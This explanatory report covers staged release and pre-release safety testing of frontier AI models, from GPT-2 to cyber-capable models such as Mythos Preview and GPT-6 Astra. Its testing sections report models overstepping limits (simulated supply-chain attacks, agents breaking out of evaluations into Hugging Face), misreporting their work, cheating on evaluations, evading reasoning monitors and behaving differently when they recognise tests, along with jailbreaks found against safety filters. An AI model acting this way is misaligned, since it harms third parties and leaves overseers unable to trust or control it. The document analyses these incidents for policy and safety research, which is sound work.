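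The board's change of mind shows that independent experts can disagree with each other and with their own earlier judgement. Their review still required the researchers to explain their work more clearly to people with no stake in publishing it, and it let the public learn how closely divided the experts were. Zhang would count the virus as a destructive technology and GPT-2 as a deceptive one, so the virus's graver hazard may well have justified the more formal review. But GPT-2's less serious hazard was also a weaker reason to withhold it.

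### Five tests of legitimacy

These comparisons suggest five conditions for withholding a model to be legitimate research practice. The developer should state a specific hazard and show the evidence for it to someone independent. It should give researchers enough access to study the hazard, set a date or condition for reviewing the decision, and have no hidden commercial motive. The table applies these conditions to GPT-2.

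| Test | February 2019 | November 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| A stated hazard | Partly met: a list of misuses, with no estimate of their likelihood or severity | Largely met: published findings on credibility, detection and retraining for propaganda |
| Evidence shown to someone independent | Barely met: some outsiders commented on drafts of the announcement | Partly met: four institutions had studied the model, but OpenAI chose them and kept the decision to itself |
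| Research access | Not met, except for the smallest version | Met |
| A date or condition for review | Partly met: a public discussion in six months, but no plan for release | Met: OpenAI held the discussion, said what might stop the release, and completed it |
| No hidden commercial motive | Outsiders could not tell | Still uncertain, but OpenAI had not kept the model as a product |

OpenAI's conduct improved a good deal after a poor start, and several of the improvements matched what its critics had asked for. EFF had wanted academics to have the full model, and Zhang had wanted a specific release date. Zelikman doubted that anyone could choose such a date sensibly, but a developer can set a date for reviewing its decision without knowing the outcome. In August OpenAI said it expected to release the full model in a few months unless a partner's findings or misuse of the 774-million-parameter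 version led it to reconsider. Outsiders could hold it to that statement more easily than to the vague concern it had expressed in February.

When access depends on the developer's goodwill, a researcher who publishes unflattering results may fear being denied the next model. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposes that a neutral "staged release board" choose who gets early access, which would reduce that fear and bring in a wider range of uses. OpenAI's partners had no such protection, but the findings they published about GPT-2 were not reassuring.

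Motive is the hardest condition to judge. Some critics called the February announcement a publicity stunt, and VentureBeat noted that OpenAI changed its nonprofit status in March and then raised $1 billion from Microsoft. The timing is suggestive but doesn't prove a motive. The release of the weights in November suggests that OpenAI did not plan to sell GPT-2, but it doesn't rule out a wish for publicity, because OpenAI already had the attention by then. Outsiders are unlikely to settle the question from public statements. They have less need to if the developer has shown its evidence to someone independent and accepted a date for review, since a real hazard can justify withholding a model even when the company also benefits from the publicity.

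## How staged release works and how much time it buys

Before each step of a staged release, the developer has to settle who gets access next, what it will monitor while they use the model, what would make it stop, and who decides. Early users normally reach the model through the developer's servers or a cloud service, so the developer can still cut them off.

OpenAI staged the release of GPT-2 largely to learn about the model. A developer with that aim should give access first to critical researchers. A developer can also stage a release to give the people at risk a head start, which helps most if the first access goes to those who maintain the systems an attacker would target. Anthropic chose its first partners for Claude Mythos Preview in 2026 on this basis.

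### Why Anthropic held back Mythos Preview

An attacker usually breaks into a computer by finding a flaw in its software, called a vulnerability, and writing an exploit, which uses the flaw to do something the owner never allowed. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maker doesn't know about. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that Mythos Preview had found thousands of zero-days within weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. The model had also combined several flaws in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, to go from an ordinary user account to complete control of a machine.

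Anthropic expected other developers to build similar models before long, and thought that some might not deploy them safely. It therefore offered Mythos Preview to organisations that maintain important software so they could fix flaws in that software first. It did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available. It planned to test new safeguards on a less dangerous model and later release other models in Mythos Preview's class.

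### From 50 organisations to general release

The first group consisted of eleven launch partners (including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation) and more than 40 other organisations. Anthropic promised them up to $100 million in free use. In June, it added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements first. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of these partners could affect more than 100 million people.

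General release came sooner than Anthropic's June announcement suggested. On 2 June Anthropic wrote that general release would need highly robust safeguards, which neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built. A week later it announced a wider release of Claude Fable 5, a version of its Mythos class, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). The safeguards may have been nearly ready on 2 June, but neither of Anthropic's Glasswing announcements had set a measurable standard for them, so outsiders had no standard against which to judge Fable 5.

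Vetted organisations got a less restricted model, Mythos 5. The temporary US export controls applied to Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Anthropic suspended access to both on 12 June, as Red Hot Cyber reports.

By autumn, Anthropic was mostly deciding which safeguards to apply to which users. Liu explains in *Anthropic Trusted Access For Claude Mythos 5.1 & Fable 5.1* that the two are the same model, but Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards for vetted users. In August, Anthropic began using Mythos 5 to run code scans for business customers, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Expands Mythos 5 Access to More Defenders*. On 6 October, it opened three tiers of access to security teams that apply and qualify.

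### Finding flaws faster than people can repair them

In its first progress report, *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic said that it and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by late May. Mozilla fixed 271 in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model.

Progress was much slower in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects. Outside security firms check some of the candidate flaws before anyone reports them, and Anthropic sends others straight to the maintainers. Anthropic publishes the totals on a dashboard. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) shared the May figures with a security mailing list, and Anthropic (2026) has since updated them.

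| Open-source flaws | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported, with no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The November figures include flaws found by other Claude models. Over these 164 days, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers patched about three. At that rate, maintainers would need more than three and a half years to clear the existing reports, even if no new ones arrived. The real backlog is smaller, because some reports are false alarms and maintainers sometimes patch a flaw without announcing it. Even so, some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down as early as May.

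Companies that repair their own code can move faster. In three weeks, users of Anthropic's Claude Security product patched more than 2,100 flaws with Claude Opus 4.7, a model already available to the public.

Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared the dashboard with Anthropic's ledger of individual findings. The dashboard showed 421 patched flaws, but the ledger showed only 202, plus 245 findings that Anthropic had withdrawn. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells information about vulnerabilities, but anyone can repeat his count. He still considers such models very useful for finding flaws.

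### Whether Anthropic overstated the danger

Sceptics argued that older or smaller models could do much of what Anthropic had advertised. The security startup AISLE claimed that some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. In curl, a heavily audited data-transfer tool, Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability, and curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than earlier tools. Others pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored similarly on many tests, yet its launch caused no catastrophe.

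The research organisation Epoch AI weighed these objections in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It combined about fifteen cybersecurity tests, most of them measuring exploit development, and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead of it. Some comparisons that made the two models look equal had used an early version of Mythos Preview, and others had used tests on which both models scored near the maximum.

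Epoch AI was less sure that Mythos Preview was much better at finding flaws. Serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 large organisations rose to 262% above their 2025 level in May, but Anthropic had just given its partners a lot of free computing. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same amount of computing. Anthropic still had a good reason to restrict the model, because an attacker needs a working exploit as well as a flaw. But there is less reason to think that defenders needed Mythos Preview to start repairing their software.

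The accusation of a commercial motive rests mostly on circumstantial evidence. Tech Newsday's *Anthropic expands Claude Mythos to 150 organizations across 15 countries* (2026) notes that Anthropic announced the June expansion a day after revealing that it had filed for a possible stock market flotation. The free credits also introduced large companies to a model they would later pay for. These facts suggest a commercial motive but, as with GPT-2, such a motive doesn't rule out a real danger.

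In its May report, Anthropic answers some of its critics without naming them. It cites favourable results from outside testers, including Mozilla and UK AISI, and explains that it cannot describe most flaws until users have installed the fixes. In the meantime, it publishes a hash of each finding it has reported or plans to report. When it later reveals the details, anyone can check that they match the hash. Until then, the hash can't show whether the flaw is serious, so the public must wait for much of the evidence that would justify the restriction.

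### Releasing Astra without its strongest cyber functions

In September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra but reserved advanced cybersecurity work for a small group of testers. *Path to Astra* (2026) rated the model "Critical" for cybersecurity, the first OpenAI model to reach that level. The rating means Astra can find zero-days and develop exploits for many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

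The testers include the US government and companies that protect critical infrastructure, according to Fortune (2026), but OpenAI declined to name the companies. OpenAI planned to watch how Astra performed with these testers and then admit more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Fortune also reports that OpenAI regards sales for cyber defence as a critical source of revenue, so it has a commercial reason to widen access as well as a security reason to limit it.

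Strangers can send requests to Astra, which they could not do with Mythos Preview, so protection depends on the safeguards refusing the dangerous ones. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of a set of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for its predecessor. If each attempt independently had an 8.5% chance of success, someone who made ten would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI therefore adds filters and account monitoring outside the model. It accepts this risk so that the public can use Astra for everything else.

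### Staging as a route to open weights

Some developers of open models also stage their releases. On 14 August the Chinese company Z.ai announced that it would hold back the weights of its new model, GLM-5.3, for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai gave selected security partners controlled access while it tested and strengthened the safeguards. Z.ai also offered to scan open-source projects for their maintainers.

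*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts Z.ai's temporary restriction on GLM-5.3 with the registration that OpenAI and Anthropic require for their strongest cyber models. According to noze's *GLM-5.3*, the weights appeared on 25 August, three days early. Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people used them after that.

| | Mythos Preview | Astra's strongest cyber functions | GLM-5.3 |
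|---|---|---|---|
| First users | About 50 organisations, mostly maintaining important software | A small group of testers, including the US government | Selected security partners |
| What the company watches | Flaws found, reported and patched | How the model performs with the testers | Safety tests with the partners |
| Condition for the next step | Strong enough safeguards, with no stated measure | OpenAI's confidence that the safeguards are well calibrated | The end of a two-week delay |
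| Final step | Similar models for the public, with safeguards | Wider access for approved defenders | Public weights |
| Who decides | Anthropic, subject to government orders | OpenAI | Z.ai |

None of the three companies seems to have said in advance what result would cancel the next step. In August 2019, OpenAI had named findings that might make it reconsider the next step in releasing GPT-2.

### How long before an open model catches up

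A head start lasts only until attackers can get a comparable model without safeguards. They might steal one, get one from a careless seller, or download one once somebody publishes the weights. The timing of the last is the easiest to estimate.

Epoch AI found that, on an index of general ability, the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the lag on cyber tasks at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. On short tasks, GLM-5.2, published in June, matched a closed model from February, but on long simulated attacks it matched one from the previous November. CAISI also judged its cyber abilities similar to those of the February model.

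The lag could be longer. *How far behind are open models* argues that public tests understate the general gap by almost a factor of two. UK AISI also warns that its figures don't predict how soon open models will match a jump as large as Mythos Preview's. But a developer can shorten the lag by distillation, which means training its model on another model's answers. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested, but did not prove, that Z.ai had done this with GLM-5.2. If rivals do catch up this way, restricting access to a model also slows them down.

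Defenders need time to write a patch, and users need time to install it. Anthropic says a serious flaw takes two weeks to patch on average. If a patch appears before the usual 90-day disclosure deadline, researchers normally wait about 45 days after the patch to publish the flaw's details, to give users time to update. The table counts days from the announcement of the closed model, treating four months as 122 days and seven months as 213.

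| Time to repair a flaw | Total | Latest safe day to find it, with a four-month lag | Latest safe day, with a seven-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two weeks to patch, 45 days to install | 59 days | Day 63 | Day 154 |
| 90 days to patch, 45 days to install | 135 days | None; 13 days too late even if found at once | Day 78 |

A four-month lead is therefore useful to a company that starts immediately and repairs its own code, but it is too short for slow maintainers. The first row is probably optimistic because the two-week average presumably leaves out flaws that nobody has patched yet. Neither row includes the time security firms take to check a finding. A hospital whose supplier patches promptly may also need more than 45 days if it has to test each update with its medical equipment. Z.ai's delay was about long enough for maintainers to write an average patch, but not for users to install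 it too.

Mythos Preview's actual lead may have been about 140 days, if GLM-5.3 matched its capability, as Nathan Lambert, an advocate of open models, has argued. The match is uncertain because in Z.ai's own tests, GLM-5.3 beat Fable 5 at reproducing known flaws but trailed it at developing exploits, the skill in which Mythos Preview had advanced most. If Lambert is right, Anthropic's dashboard roughly shows what defenders had done in open-source software by the time GLM-5.3 caught up. When Garrity examined it in September, it listed 26,153 findings and 421 patches, less than 2% of the number of findings.

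Unfinished repairs don't necessarily lead to disaster. More than a month after GLM-5.3's weights came out, Lambert saw little public evidence of harm and concluded that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos itself had leaked in April. A wave of critical flaws in widely used software followed, which people called "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stands by his view but admits he is nervous about it. The wave is hard to interpret because defenders disclose more flaws when their tools improve, whether or not attackers are exploiting them.

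### What staging depends on

Staged release works only if the weights stay secret. Glasswing partners use Mythos Preview through Anthropic's service or large cloud providers, so they don't need a copy of the weights. But a thief who copied the weights would end the defenders' head start at once, perhaps without the defenders knowing.

Staged release also depends on choosing the right partners. Anthropic sensibly favours organisations whose failure could affect millions of people, and a hospital outside the programme benefits if the maker of its software is inside. But Anthropic expects hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers to need the most advanced tools, and by June it had admitted about 200 organisations. Axios called the developers "kingmakers" because access to their models gives some security teams an advantage over others. Anthropic has suggested that an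 independent body might eventually be best placed to run such projects.

Restrictions can also hurt defenders in an emergency. When Hugging Face investigated the break-in by OpenAI's agents, safeguards on leading American models blocked its requests for help, so it used the open-weight GLM-5.2. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders had been getting such refusals and that OpenAI introduced a more permissive model for vetted users in August. A team that hasn't been vetted still has good reason to keep an open model on its own machines.

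Outsiders can't readily judge whether the companies chose their partners well, because they don't have full lists of them. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reports that Anthropic declined to name the organisations it added in June. Confidentiality may protect partners from attack, but it also hides any favouritism. The public also can't check whether a partner has misused its access, or whether a developer would stop if it found misuse. Garrity could question the number of patches because Anthropic had published two conflicting sets of records, but those records cover flaws in other people's software and contain nothing about Anthropic's own decisions to widen access.

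## What a safety review before release can find and miss

A developer can hold back a dangerous model only if somebody finds the danger first. In a safety review, testers choose which risks to examine, measure what the model could do without its safeguards, try to get past the safeguards, and watch how it behaves when working alone. Somebody then decides whether the results are good enough to release the model.

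### Choosing the risks

Testers mostly find the dangers they test for, so a review can miss one that nobody thought of. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers three kinds of severe risk: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement (using a model to speed up the development of better ones). The card for OpenAI's previous flagship, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), also lists tests of health advice, false statements and answers to users under 18.

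Testers also have to decide what counts as a good result. Anthropic argued in November 2026 that counting refusals can mislead, according to Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. A model that refuses every question about suicide would get a perfect score, but a patient who asks a hospital's chatbot such a question may need sympathy and a way to reach human help. Anthropic wants testers to define the behaviour they are looking for before they start, and to ask psychologists, biologists and other specialists what a good answer would be.

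### Testing dangerous capabilities

To measure hacking ability, UK AISI builds cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for a model to break into. One of them, The Last Ones, imitates a company's network and takes 32 steps to take over. The institute estimates that people would need 20 hours to do this. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps. It did so in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 steps per attempt.

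This result gave the public evidence from outside Anthropic to support the company's warnings about Mythos Preview. If Anthropic had published the weights, many more people could have run similar tests, but attackers would also have had the model from that day.

The institute concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them, because the test range had no active defenders and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. But the model was still improving when it reached the limit on computing, so an attacker with more computing power might do better.

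UK AISI later built a much better defended range, Zero Energy. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that two versions of Astra solved it in every completed run, devising new techniques as they did so. The institute had expected the range to remain useful for months, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. Zero Energy had automated protection but still no human defenders, and a misconfigured router let the models skip the outer machines. The table adds results from Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* and Shah's *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (2026).

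| Range | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | Averaged 16 of 32 steps; never finished |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, first version tested | Averaged 22 steps; finished 3 of 10 attempts |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | Finished 2 of 10 attempts |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer version | Finished 6 of 10 attempts |
| Cooling Tower, an industrial system | Mythos Preview, first version tested | Never finished |
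| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer version | Finished 3 of 10 attempts |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every time |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | Solved in every completed run; median 42.6 hours and $429 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | Solved in every completed run; median 15.4 hours and $168 |

Ten attempts per version are too few for fine comparisons. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good at The Last Ones, luck would produce a gap at least as large as 3 successes versus 6 about 37% of the time. The newer version is more likely to be a real improvement because it also finished Cooling Tower, which no model had done before.

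A high score can also reflect something other than skill. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write exploits for known flaws, but OpenAI worried that the answers had been in Astra's training data. OpenAI then built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web programs. Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two zero-days (previously unknown flaws) that it found during the test. Models sometimes cheat too, and in July 2026 UK AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

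### Testing the safeguards

Testers next try to make the protected model give forbidden help. The simplest method is to send it a list of harmful requests and count the refusals, but real users can rephrase a request after a refusal. Kumari describes Anthropic's example of a user who gradually seeks help with a romance scam while claiming to help a widowed relative find a partner. Each question seems harmless, but together they show that the user intends to target vulnerable people. Anthropic therefore has a second model play the user, and fails the tested model if it gives an unacceptable answer at any point.

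Companies also use models to grade the answers, which lets them test far more conversations than people could read. But a grading model may pass an answer because it contains a warning, even though dangerous instructions follow.

These tests can be more thorough when testers have private access. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic and OpenAI gave UK AISI and CAISI non-public versions of the filters that detect dangerous requests. The testers found several ways past the filters, including disguising a request in code and using universal jailbreaks, which are general methods for getting round a model's safety rules. The companies used these findings to strengthen their safeguards.

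Safeguards have improved. *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a December 2025 release from Britain's Department for Science, Innovation & Technology, reports that the time UK AISI's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between generations of models. But the testers still found a way past every system they tested. Several hours may put off a casual user, but someone planning a serious attack can easily spend that long.

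### Testing the model's own conduct

A model can also cause harm that nobody asked for. To test for this, reviewers give it a job and watch whether it deceives its user or goes beyond its instructions. UK AISI tested Astra this way before its public release, in a simulation where the model could carry out a supply-chain attack, which means corrupting software so that it harms the people who install it.

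Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed an attack in 29.2% of runs, against 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5. It created fake identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. When the institute rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally attacked targets on the simulated internet. It often asked for permission first and got an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated the reply as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

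OpenAI's own tests were more favourable. The company reported that Astra was better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that it acted more as its developers intended. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misconduct as Sol. Both results can be true, because most coding tasks presumably give a model little opportunity for a supply-chain attack. A model could therefore behave better in ordinary work and worse in the unusual situations UK AISI created.

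OpenAI's card, dated 3 September, has a section on UK AISI's alignment tests, so the company had at least some of the institute's findings when it released Astra. The release was not necessarily reckless, because the institute had switched off filters that OpenAI uses to block such attacks. But UK AISI published its result on 28 September, so for 25 days the public had to decide whether to trust Astra without seeing that result.

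### OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

On the day UK AISI published that result, OpenAI said it had shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model misreported what it had done in some tests and tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, told the *Wall Street Journal* that it did worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, according to the Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*.

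According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, part of the difficulty was that OpenAI had made the model less likely to give up on hard tasks but also had to stop that persistence from leading to unsafe or unauthorised actions.

This is the clearest case so far of a review keeping a faulty model from the public. If OpenAI had published the weights without testing, outsiders might have found the same faults, but only after people had begun relying on the model. The decision also gives some reason to trust the company's later approvals, because it shows OpenAI's reviewers can reject a model weeks before its launch.

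However, outsiders still can't tell how high OpenAI's standard is. The company released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. According to OpenAI's card, quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), the model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting its work. OpenAI had rejected GPT-6.1 partly because of how it reported its work. GPT-6.2 may report its work much better than GPT-6.1 but still worse than GPT-6, or OpenAI may have lowered its standard. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) quotes OpenAI's general reason for rejecting GPT-6.1 but doesn't give a score that would have been good enough.

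### What a clean record proves

Suppose testers run a model 100 times and it never does anything dangerous. If each trial independently has a probability p of failure, the chance of 100 clean trials is (1 − p)^100. This chance is 5% when p is 2.95%, and smaller when p is higher. Statisticians therefore call 2.95% the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate.

For n clean trials, the bound is the value of p for which (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is about 3/n.

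| Clean trials | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures in a million uses at that rate | Chance that this many trials would reveal a fault that occurs once in 1,000 uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 259,000 | 1% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 29,500 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 2,990 | 63% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 | Over 99.9% |

The true failure rate could be very low or even zero, but 100 trials without a failure are not enough to rule out a rate of nearly 3%. That rate would be intolerable if each failure meant omitting an allergy or helping with a weapon.

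Reviews are much better at finding common faults than at ruling out rare ones. If a model attacks in 29.2% of runs, as GPT-6.2 Astra did, ten runs have a 97% chance of including at least one attack. To show that a failure happens less than once in a million uses, testers would need about three million clean trials. Those would cost about $500 million at $168 each, the median cost of an Astra run on Zero Energy.

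GPT-5.5's record of no attacks in the supply-chain test is also less reassuring than it looks. The percentages for Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol are consistent with 48 runs each. If UK AISI also ran the test 48 times on GPT-5.5, that model's true attack rate could still be as high as 6%, about the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's.

### Why real use differs from the tests

The calculation also assumes that testers draw their trials at random from the situations in which the model will be used after release, which they can't do because those situations haven't happened yet. A hospital's patients may use a language the testers left out, or have an unusual combination of illnesses. The trials may not be independent either. After 100 runs on one simulated network, testers know a lot about the model's behavior on that network but much less about its behavior on others.

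Rare failures that a safety review misses are more dangerous because people who want to cause harm search for them. If one wording in a million gets past a model's filters, random testing will almost certainly miss it, but an attacker who finds it can keep using it and tell others.

The tests can also exaggerate the danger. UK AISI designed its simulation to bring out misconduct, so Astra's 29.2% is not a forecast of how often it would attack anyone in ordinary use. OpenAI's 54,000 coding tasks are closer to real work, but they came from inside an AI company, whose work is very different from a hospital's.

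### Short reviews and models that recognise tests

Outside reviewers sometimes get less than a week with a model before release, and sometimes more than 20 working days. The median GPT-6 Astra run on Zero Energy took 42.6 hours, so a team with seven days could complete only three in sequence. It could run many copies at once, but if it then found a mistake in the set-up, like the one in UK AISI's router, repeating the runs would take almost two more days. A short review is also likely to underestimate a model that does better with more compute, as Mythos Preview did.

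More time for testing wouldn't solve the problem of models that behave differently when they recognise a test. O'Brien explains in *Evaluation Awareness* that frontier models can often tell tests from real use, and that some then appear less capable or better behaved than they are. If a dangerous model did this in every test, passing any number of them would be no evidence that it was safe.

UK AISI thinks the main limitation of its supply-chain tests is that Astra may have behaved differently because it noticed signs of a simulation. It might have been more careful, or more reckless because it expected no real victims. After reading the transcripts and considering earlier incidents, the institute thinks Astra might attempt a supply-chain attack outside a simulation.

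The problem seems to be growing. OpenAI's card reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra. In some tests, it was also better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. Mowshowitz therefore suspects that the two models' similar scores on alignment tests hide a decline in alignment. This is plausible, but the scores can't confirm it. Apollo Research (2026), an organisation that tests models for hidden misconduct, wants outside evaluators to have deeper access, including to what happens inside a model as it works.

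### Changes after the review

Even accurate test results can go out of date. In October 2024, UK AISI listed changes that might call for new tests, such as connecting a model to web search, letting it read longer documents, or allowing customers to train it further. People may also discover ways to get more out of a model that hasn't changed. If a hospital first used a model to summarise records and later let it order medicines, tests of the summaries would not show whether the orders were safe.

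The developer may also change the model itself. UK AISI was testing a newer version of Mythos Preview about a month after Anthropic announced the original.

### Harm before release

From 11 to 13 July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of an internal cybersecurity evaluation and into Hugging Face's systems. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack, and they seemed to do so mainly to learn how the evaluation's scoring worked.

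The agents were taking the kind of test that a review before release requires. A rule that only kept untested models from the public would not have protected Hugging Face, and requiring more tests without better isolation could have put more outsiders at risk.

Other testers have had similar accidents. Help Net Security reports that Claude models got into the systems of three organisations during Anthropic's evaluations, after a mistake left a testing environment connected to the internet. UK AISI had an incident in which agents took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations, during an exercise that it describes as 122 runs with seven models.

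Harm can begin even earlier, during training. On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in training got round a restriction on internet access and reached a public chatbot. Mint reports that a monitor alerted OpenAI after 15 minutes, but that the company took about two and a half more hours to stop the run. OpenAI then paused training of its most capable models. According to Bloomberg, it resumed training after cutting off the models' internet access.

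METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025) argues that testing before release suits products such as cars and toys, which mainly endanger the people who use them. A powerful AI model can harm others while it is still inside the company, because thieves may steal it, employees may misuse it, or it may pursue aims that nobody intended. A developer can quickly take a model offline, but it has to guard the weights against theft for as long as it keeps them.

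METR considers testing before release necessary, but it wants developers to test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use as well, to forecast what the next model will be able to do, and to avoid building models that their safeguards can't handle. It also recommends better security, monitoring of internal use and stronger protection for whistleblowers.

Apollo Research wants outsiders to assess training runs to study how models develop scheming, the covert pursuit of aims their developers did not intend. An independent assessor could look at confidential records and publish only its conclusion. Apollo Research concedes that developers understand their own training runs far better than outsiders do. But it argues that detecting scheming takes different expertise, which one organisation could build up by working with several developers. Apollo Research tested GPT-6 Astra for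 OpenAI and could gain from such arrangements. Even so, assessors who see only the finished model have little chance of learning when a fault appeared, whereas the hospital could find this out from Apertus's published checkpoints.

### Reporting on internal deployment

Outsiders can't ask for an assessment of a model they don't know about. Charnock and colleagues propose that developers regularly disclose how they use models for important internal work, such as AI research, writing training data and testing other models. SB 53 already requires quarterly summaries of developers' assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for information on how developers use their models. But neither specifies what developers should disclose about internal deployment.

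| Subject | What developers would disclose |
|---|---|
| Capabilities | How internal models differ from public ones; scores on tests of AI research skills |
| Use | Which tasks the models do; how long they work without human direction; what share of changes to the training software a human expert reviews |
| Safeguards | How staff monitor the models; whether staff have tested if a model can fool the monitors |
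| Governance | Which uses the company forbids; who has access; how it responds to worrying behaviour |

A full public account could reveal trade secrets or help a model or an attacker evade the monitors. Charnock and colleagues therefore propose that companies publish summaries and give the sensitive details to regulators and trusted assessors. They admit that a company that reports its models work with little supervision may still damage its reputation, which gives it a reason to be vague.

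The question about fooling the monitors is the most useful, because answering it requires evidence that a safeguard works. Before July, OpenAI could have reported in good faith that its agents were isolated. A reader would have learned more from an account of somebody trying to break that isolation.

These disclosures are simplest to require at release, when developers already publish system cards. OpenAI's card for GPT-6.2 has a section on internal deployment, and Mowshowitz reports that the company had already been using the models itself. So the public learned about this use only after it had begun.

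Requiring developers to report when they release a model would also rush the people who do the safety work. Companies are usually in a hurry to launch, so managers will press staff to finish anything that delays it, even if quality suffers. The rule would also not cover models that a company uses for months and never releases, and it might lead people to believe such models are harmless. Requiring a report before internal use would produce it in time, but developers often start using new versions, and each one would create another rush.

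Regular reports would reduce this pressure. Charnock and colleagues suggest reporting test scores at each major internal update or every 90 days, whichever comes first. If reports were only quarterly, a company would often judge a newer model by an older one's results. That is reasonable if models improve slowly and the safeguards are somewhat stronger than needed. But Mythos Preview improved markedly in about a month, so developers would need safeguards strong enough for the models they expect to have by the next report.

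## Government review before release

Developers ran or invited most of the tests described so far, and they decided what to do about the results. Governments can take part of that decision away from them. The United States asks developers to submit their most capable models before release, and Britain tests the models that developers agree to share. China makes companies pass a security assessment before they offer a chatbot to the public. The European Union (EU) lets developers release models without permission but can punish them afterwards.

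### The American order

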